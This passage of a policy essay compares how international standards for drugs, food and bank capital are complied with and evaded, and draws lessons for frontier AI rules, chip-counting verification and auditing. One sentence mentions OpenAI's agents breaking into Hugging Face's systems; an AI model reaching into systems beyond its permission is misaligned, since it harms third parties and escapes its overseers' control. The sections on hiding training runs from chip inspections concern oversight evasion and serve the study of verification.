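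Mortgage lending provides some evidence of what a ceiling can do. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from state laws against predatory lending. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that national banks in states with such laws then made more loans with penalties for early repayment, relative to national banks in other states. Where national banks had a large share of the market, competing lenders also began to offer riskier mortgages, though they were still subject to state law. A federal rule that freed only some AI developers from state law could put the same pressure on the rest.

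Supporters of pre-emption argue that complying with fifty state rulebooks would be expensive, especially for small companies. That is a reasonable worry about the future, but the three existing frontier laws are too similar to be good evidence for it.

### Which way companies' thresholds have moved

There are few public rules on AI that a common standard could weaken, so developers' own thresholds are the best available baseline. Developers have both tightened and loosened these thresholds since early 2025.

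Companies have applied some thresholds even when it was inconvenient. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons, and OpenAI did something similar for its ChatGPT agent that July. Companies have also changed which risks they cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but later covered manipulation in a separate framework it wrote for European and Californian regulators. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

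Developers have weakened their promises about what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It says it would announce the change, check that the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, reasoning that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

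SB 53 allows a large developer to lower the standard in its own framework, as long as it does so publicly. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law sets no minimum that the new version must meet.

OpenAI and Anthropic both make the argument that governments made before Basel I, that a careful competitor loses business to a careless one. A legal minimum would weaken that argument, because the careless competitor would have to meet it too. Governments could most easily agree on a minimum that matches what the leading developers already do. It would cost those developers almost nothing but would still stop them from citing a rival's lower standards as a reason to go below it.

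## Whether countries do what they agreed

A legal minimum restrains a careless competitor only if the competitor's government enforces it, and ICH, Codex and the Basel Committee cannot fine a government that doesn't. Other pressures partly substitute for fines, but each affects some countries much more than others.

Investors and companies put the steadiest pressure on countries to comply. A bank from a country with lax supervisors pays more to borrow abroad, and a drug company may delay seeking approval in a country that requires its own paperwork. Lenders can demand changes directly, as the International Monetary Fund did in 1997 when it made bank reform a condition of rescue loans to Indonesia, Thailand and South Korea. Exporting countries can sue, but the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after losing its case. Officials can also embarrass one another by publishing a list of offenders,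 as the Financial Action Task Force does, or by grading each other's rules.

### Drug regulators report on themselves

Every few years, ICH commissions a survey of how far regulators use its guidelines, which it sorts into three tiers. Regulators must implement the three Tier 1 guidelines before joining. The five Tier 2 guidelines cover side-effect reporting, the shared medical dictionary and the common dossier. Among members that joined after the founders, the implementation rate for the Tier 2 guidelines rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024 (Eglovitch, 2024, *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation*).

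ICH uses the survey results to check which regulators may stand for election to its management committee. This gives regulators a reason to implement the guidelines, but also a reason to exaggerate, since they describe their own performance. The research centre that runs the survey therefore asks drug companies as well. In 2024, 26 companies answered, and their answers mostly matched the regulators'. This is a useful check, but a company has little to gain by criticising an agency that is reviewing its drug.

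The upward trend is also less reliable than it looks, because the group of regulators changed between surveys. Britain, for example, was still in the EU in 2019. The 2024 figures don't quite match either. According to GMP Publishing's *ICH*, nine of the ten newer members had implemented at least 80% of the Tier 2 guidelines, and the lowest score was 40%. Those ten would average at least 76%, so the 73% figure must come from a different group or a different way of counting.

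The survey separates implementing a guideline from adhering to it, which means applying it adequately in daily work. Among the older members (the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada and Switzerland), implementation scores for a selection of newer guidelines ran from 86% to 100%, but adherence scores ran from 28% to 86%. One of the weakest results was for the 2022 text that lets companies skip the two-year rat study. Some of the gap may only mean that regulators have had few chances to use a new guideline. Even so, these members, which wrote the guidelines, adopted nearly all of them well before they were applying them consistently.

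In a survey by ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, 48% of respondents called regulatory challenges a significant disincentive to investing in new technology, and they complained that regulators interpret the same ICH guidelines differently (SmartBrief's *Industry, regulators rally against barriers to innovation*). In another ISPE survey, only a small fraction of companies were ready to use a guideline for developing laboratory tests, and one reason they gave was that not all regulators around the world had accepted it. A company gains little from following a common guideline in one country if it still has to do the work the old way for another.

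### Codex keeps no score

Codex used to ask governments to notify it when they accepted a standard, in full or with deviations. Few did, and Codex abolished the procedure in 2005. Nobody now keeps a full record of which countries apply which standards.

Researchers have had to make their own comparisons. In 2014 the economists Yuan Li and John Beghin scored national pesticide limits against the Codex ones and found wide variation between countries. Many poorer countries use the Codex limit wherever they have none of their own. The EU sets its own limits and otherwise applies a very strict default of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. But these comparisons cover only the law. Codex has thousands of pesticide limits, and a government that copied them all would get a perfect score even if it had no laboratory to test food for residues.

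### Grading each other's bank rules

The Basel Committee has the most serious system of the three. It created the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme in 2012, when people seriously doubted that banks' capital ratios meant much, according to ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50*. According to the Committee's *RCAP*, the programme assesses whether members adopt the rules on time, whether national rules match the agreed text, and whether banks that apply the rules get consistent results.

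To check a country's rules against the text, the Committee assembles a team of supervisors from other countries. The team compares the rules line by line, meets officials and banks, and estimates how much each deviation changes the capital of a sample of banks. A separate review team and a review board then check the work. The published report names the assessors and includes a reply from the country's authorities. It grades each part of the rulebook as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant, and then gives an overall grade.

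In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU's bank capital rules materially non-compliant overall, its second-worst grade. Of the 14 parts of the rulebook, eight were compliant and four largely compliant, according to the committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union concluded* (2014). The rules on banks' own credit models were materially non-compliant, mainly because of how they treated loans to governments and to companies, including small ones. The worst grade went to the rules on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Basel III makes a bank hold capital in case the other party to a derivative becomes less likely to pay. The EU had exempted many contracts with companies and public bodies from this requirement, which made it cheaper for banks to serve those customers.

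The United States was rated "largely compliant" on the same day, and every other country reviewed by then had been rated compliant. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014) reported that leaders of the European Parliament's main political groups responded by calling the Committee a body working "without legitimacy and without any transparency". The EU suffered no formal penalty, and it kept the exemption for derivatives when it rewrote its bank rules in 2024.

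Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argued that the EU had still lost influence, and quoted a senior policymaker's phrase, "compliance is influence". A country that applies the agreed rules probably does have more say over the next ones, but losing that say is a mild sanction for a market of Europe's size. The programme has done better with countries that want foreign investors to think well of them. By the end of 2014, many of the jurisdictions it had assessed had amended their rules to match the text more closely. Britain, which now receives its own grades, was "largely compliant" on two standards in December 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

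The grades involve some negotiation. In 2012 a preliminary review graded the EU's definition of capital materially non-compliant. By 2014 the grade had risen to largely compliant, and Bruegel thought European negotiators had persuaded the assessors that the deviations mattered less than they first appeared to. The wording has softened too. Since October 2025 "materially non-compliant" has been called "partially non-compliant", for clarity, according to a note on the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022), an older edition of the assessors' handbook.

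The bigger limitation is that the assessors judge the rules and not how supervisors enforce them, so a country could earn the top grade for excellent rules that its supervisors never enforce.

### Waiting for the Americans

Members of the Basel Committee agreed on the last part of Basel III in December 2017 and were due to apply it from January 2023. By the Committee's count, three quarters of member jurisdictions had published all the rules by the end of September 2026, and 47% had put all of them into effect. Around 85% were applying the new credit risk rules and the floor on banks' models, but only a little over 40% were applying the market risk rules, which cover trading losses.

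| | What applies now | What is still to come |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None of the 2017 package | Final vote expected in December 2026 |
| European Union | Everything except market risk, since January 2025 | Market risk from January 2027, with three years of relief |
| United Kingdom | None of the 2017 package | Most rules from January 2027, banks' own market-risk models from January 2028 |

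American regulators first proposed their version of the Basel III endgame rules in July 2023. They estimated that it would raise the common equity large banks needed by about 16%, and the banks campaigned hard against it. The regulators started again in March 2026, in what Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls a second full attempt. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that the central bank should finish the rules that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

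The new version would stop the largest banks from using their own models to set capital for loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). But it came with other changes that loosen the rules, including a lower risk weight on company loans for smaller banks. Together with other recent rules and proposals, it would cut the high-quality capital that regulators require by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*. American requirements exceed the Basel minimum in several places, so the United States could make this cut and still get a decent grade, even though the agreement was meant to strengthen banks after a crisis.

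Other governments used the American delay to justify their own. Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, postponed its rules by a year to get more clarity about the American plans. Its *PS1/26* (2026) also mentions competitiveness and growth. The EU postponed its market-risk rules twice, the second time after the European Commission saw other jurisdictions "failing to make progress", in the words of a Council of the EU document. The Commission had no power to delay the rules again, so it softened them. From January 2027, a temporary multiplier will offset the extra capital requirements for banks that the new rules would hurt, according to the Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*.

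Europe had also departed from the text for reasons of its own. It kept a discount on loans to small businesses, one of several deviations that generally lower requirements, as Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* notes. For most small loans the discount multiplies the requirement by 0.7619, so a bank that would need 8 of capital for a loan of 100 needs

8 × 0.7619 = 6.1.

The Committee will not publish its grades of the American and European versions of the new risk weights until the spring of 2029, more than eleven years after the agreement. Three quarters of its members have published the full rules, which is still a good result for a body with no legal power. But the United States, which once argued hardest for a high floor on banks' models, is the furthest behind, and its delay gave the others an excuse. An AI safety standard would face the same risk, since the United States would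 again be the most important member.

### One portfolio, many answers

Behaviour can differ even when the rules match exactly. In 2013 the Basel Committee gave 32 large banks the same hypothetical set of loans to governments, banks and companies and asked each to calculate the risk with its own models. The differences were enough to move some banks' capital ratios up or down by as much as two percentage points from a typical 10%, though 22 of the 32 stayed within one point.

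Suppose a bank has 10 of capital. If its model counts its loans as 100 after risk weighting, its ratio is 10%. A more optimistic model might count the same loans as 83, and a more pessimistic one as 125:

10 ÷ 83 = 12%, and 10 ÷ 125 = 8%.

Two banks with the same loans and the same capital can look very different, one very safe and the other at the legal minimum. The differences were larger for trading. For one test portfolio, banks' models produced capital requirements from about €13 million to €34 million. The banks caused some of this variation, and so did national supervisors, who had told certain banks to multiply their results by a larger safety factor.

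The Committee responded with a floor on banks' models, and the Prudential Regulation Authority cites the "worrying degree of variability" in risk weights as a reason for adopting it. The Committee thought that up to three quarters of the variation across banks' real loan books reflected actual differences in risk, but separating that part from the rest required giving every bank the same test. AI developers now measure their own models against their own thresholds, and no regulator has yet given them all the same test.

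### Passing the law and changing nothing

In *Governing Finance* (2008), the political scientist Andrew Walter studied how Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand adopted international financial standards after the 1997 crisis. He used the term "mock compliance" for cases where governments passed the right laws but failed to change how banks and companies behaved, and he tried to explain why this happened so often.

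Indonesia shows how wide the gap between rules and enforcement can be. In the early 1990s it adopted Basel's 8% capital minimum and limited how much a bank could lend to companies belonging to its owners. But owners still used their banks to fund their own businesses, and supervisors rarely stopped them. Banks reported healthy capital that depended on loans nobody expected to be repaid on time. When the crisis came, rescuing the banks cost the public roughly half of a year's national output. Indonesia then tightened its rules under pressure from the IMF, but Walter found that enforcement again lagged behind the law.

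Walter argues that mock compliance is likely when openly rejecting a standard would damage a country's standing with investors or lenders, real compliance would hurt companies with political influence, and outsiders would struggle to tell real compliance from pretence. South Korea, where reformers had more power over the banks after the crisis, came closer to real compliance than Indonesia did.

All three conditions could easily apply to AI. A government that wanted access to chips or models would find it embarrassing to refuse a common standard, and the country's leading AI developer might resent a strict one. Whether outsiders could tell that the government was only pretending to comply depends on what the standard requires.

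### What outsiders can check at an AI company

| What a rule requires | Can outsiders check it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Read it |
| Test a released model | Mostly | Repeat the tests |
| Report serious incidents | Partly | Victims, staff and journalists may reveal an unreported one |
| Declare large collections of chips | Partly | Sales records, electricity use and inspections |
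| Declare or limit a training run | Poorly | Records from inside the data centre |
| Limit how the company uses a model internally | Hardly at all | Staff, or auditors with access |

A published framework is easy to find and gives critics a standard to hold a company to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The group could not have made the accusation without the published text, but only someone with access to the company could settle the dispute.

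When an AI incident harms someone outside the company, the victim can disclose it, as Hugging Face could when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own network, outsiders would have learned of the incident only if the company or a whistleblower told them.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most independent assessments of AI rely on public information and public products. When developers give outsiders more access, they do so through private contracts and can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally, secures them and makes decisions about safety.

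Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2, which gives auditors more access to private information, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so if a government signed an AI agreement today, no auditor could assure its partners that a developer was not lying to them.

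Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's accurate conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They suggest that findings should expire automatically when the conditions they depend on change, and that a separate body should audit the auditors. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would probably gain from more auditing, but their warnings about how little auditors can now establish do little to serve that interest.

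### Counting chips

Training runs leave physical traces, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the largest runs need so many chips and so much electricity that governments could focus on five to ten companies. AI chip production is also more concentrated than nuclear equipment production, with only one to three manufacturers worldwide for many steps, compared with 6 to 59 for each item that nuclear exporters control. Belfield's plan would give each advanced chip an identity number and a registry entry, track its owners and check samples at random. An international agency would monitor whether countries supervised their developers, and countries without certified rules could not import the chips.

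One of the checks that Belfield describes works by surprise. An inspector sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with a training run that nobody declared. Suppose a company says that 100,000 chips are idle but secretly uses 10,000 of them. If the inspector tests 30 at random, the chance of hitting at least one busy chip is

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%.

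If the company uses only 1,000 chips, the same test catches it 26% of the time, and the inspector has to check about 300 chips to get back to a 95% chance of catching it. But hiding this way takes longer, because a run that passes California's threshold in just under four months on 10,000 chips would take more than three years on 1,000.

The puzzle can show whether a chip is busy but not what it is doing. Demand for chips is high, so few companies leave them idle, and inspectors would more often need to distinguish secret training from an ordinary chatbot answering customers. Belfield also assumes that better models will keep needing more computing power. If they don't, a dangerous model could be trained on a cluster too small for anyone to notice.

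In a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work while protecting secrets. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. But many of the devices did not exist yet or had never faced a determined attempt to fool them, so governments could use the methods that depend on people soonest. That makes the Paris Declaration's promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers more valuable than its modest wording suggests.

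### What became of the Seoul promises

The commitments companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are an early test of voluntary AI rules. Sixteen companies signed and four joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

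By March 2025 the evaluator METR had counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20. Companies without one included IBM, Mistral and China's Zhipu. xAI had published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Twelve in ten months is quick compared with anything in medicines or banking, but it is less impressive as a measure of safety, because the companies chose their own thresholds and only had to publish a document by the deadline.

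Companies have been less reliable about details. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information about it weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it had kept them, and the promises were worded too vaguely to establish who was right.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues more systematically assessed an earlier set of promises, which companies had made to the White House in 2023. They scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But a company that guards its weights well may prefer not to explain how, so the lowest scores may reflect secrecy as much as neglect. Outsiders cannot tell the two apart, and Walter would expect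 mock compliance under that condition.

### Brussels gets its powers

The European Union is the first large jurisdiction that can force a frontier developer to open its documents and models to inspection. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises the largest models. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer under the AI Act. In the year before enforcement began, it promised to work informally with companies that had signed the code of practice.

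Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers. The nearest guide is its record with two other laws on technology companies. In April 2025 it issued the first fines under the Digital Markets Act, against Apple and Meta, about 13 months after the companies had to start complying. Under the Digital Services Act, it took about 27 months to fine X, the social network. At a similar pace, the first fine against an AI developer would come between the autumn of 2027 and the end of 2028.

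The Commission's power to demand documents and access may matter sooner. It lets the Commission see some of what foreign governments, journalists and most auditors cannot, without first proving a violation. Other countries would benefit only if the Commission could share its findings with them, and no agreement yet requires it to.
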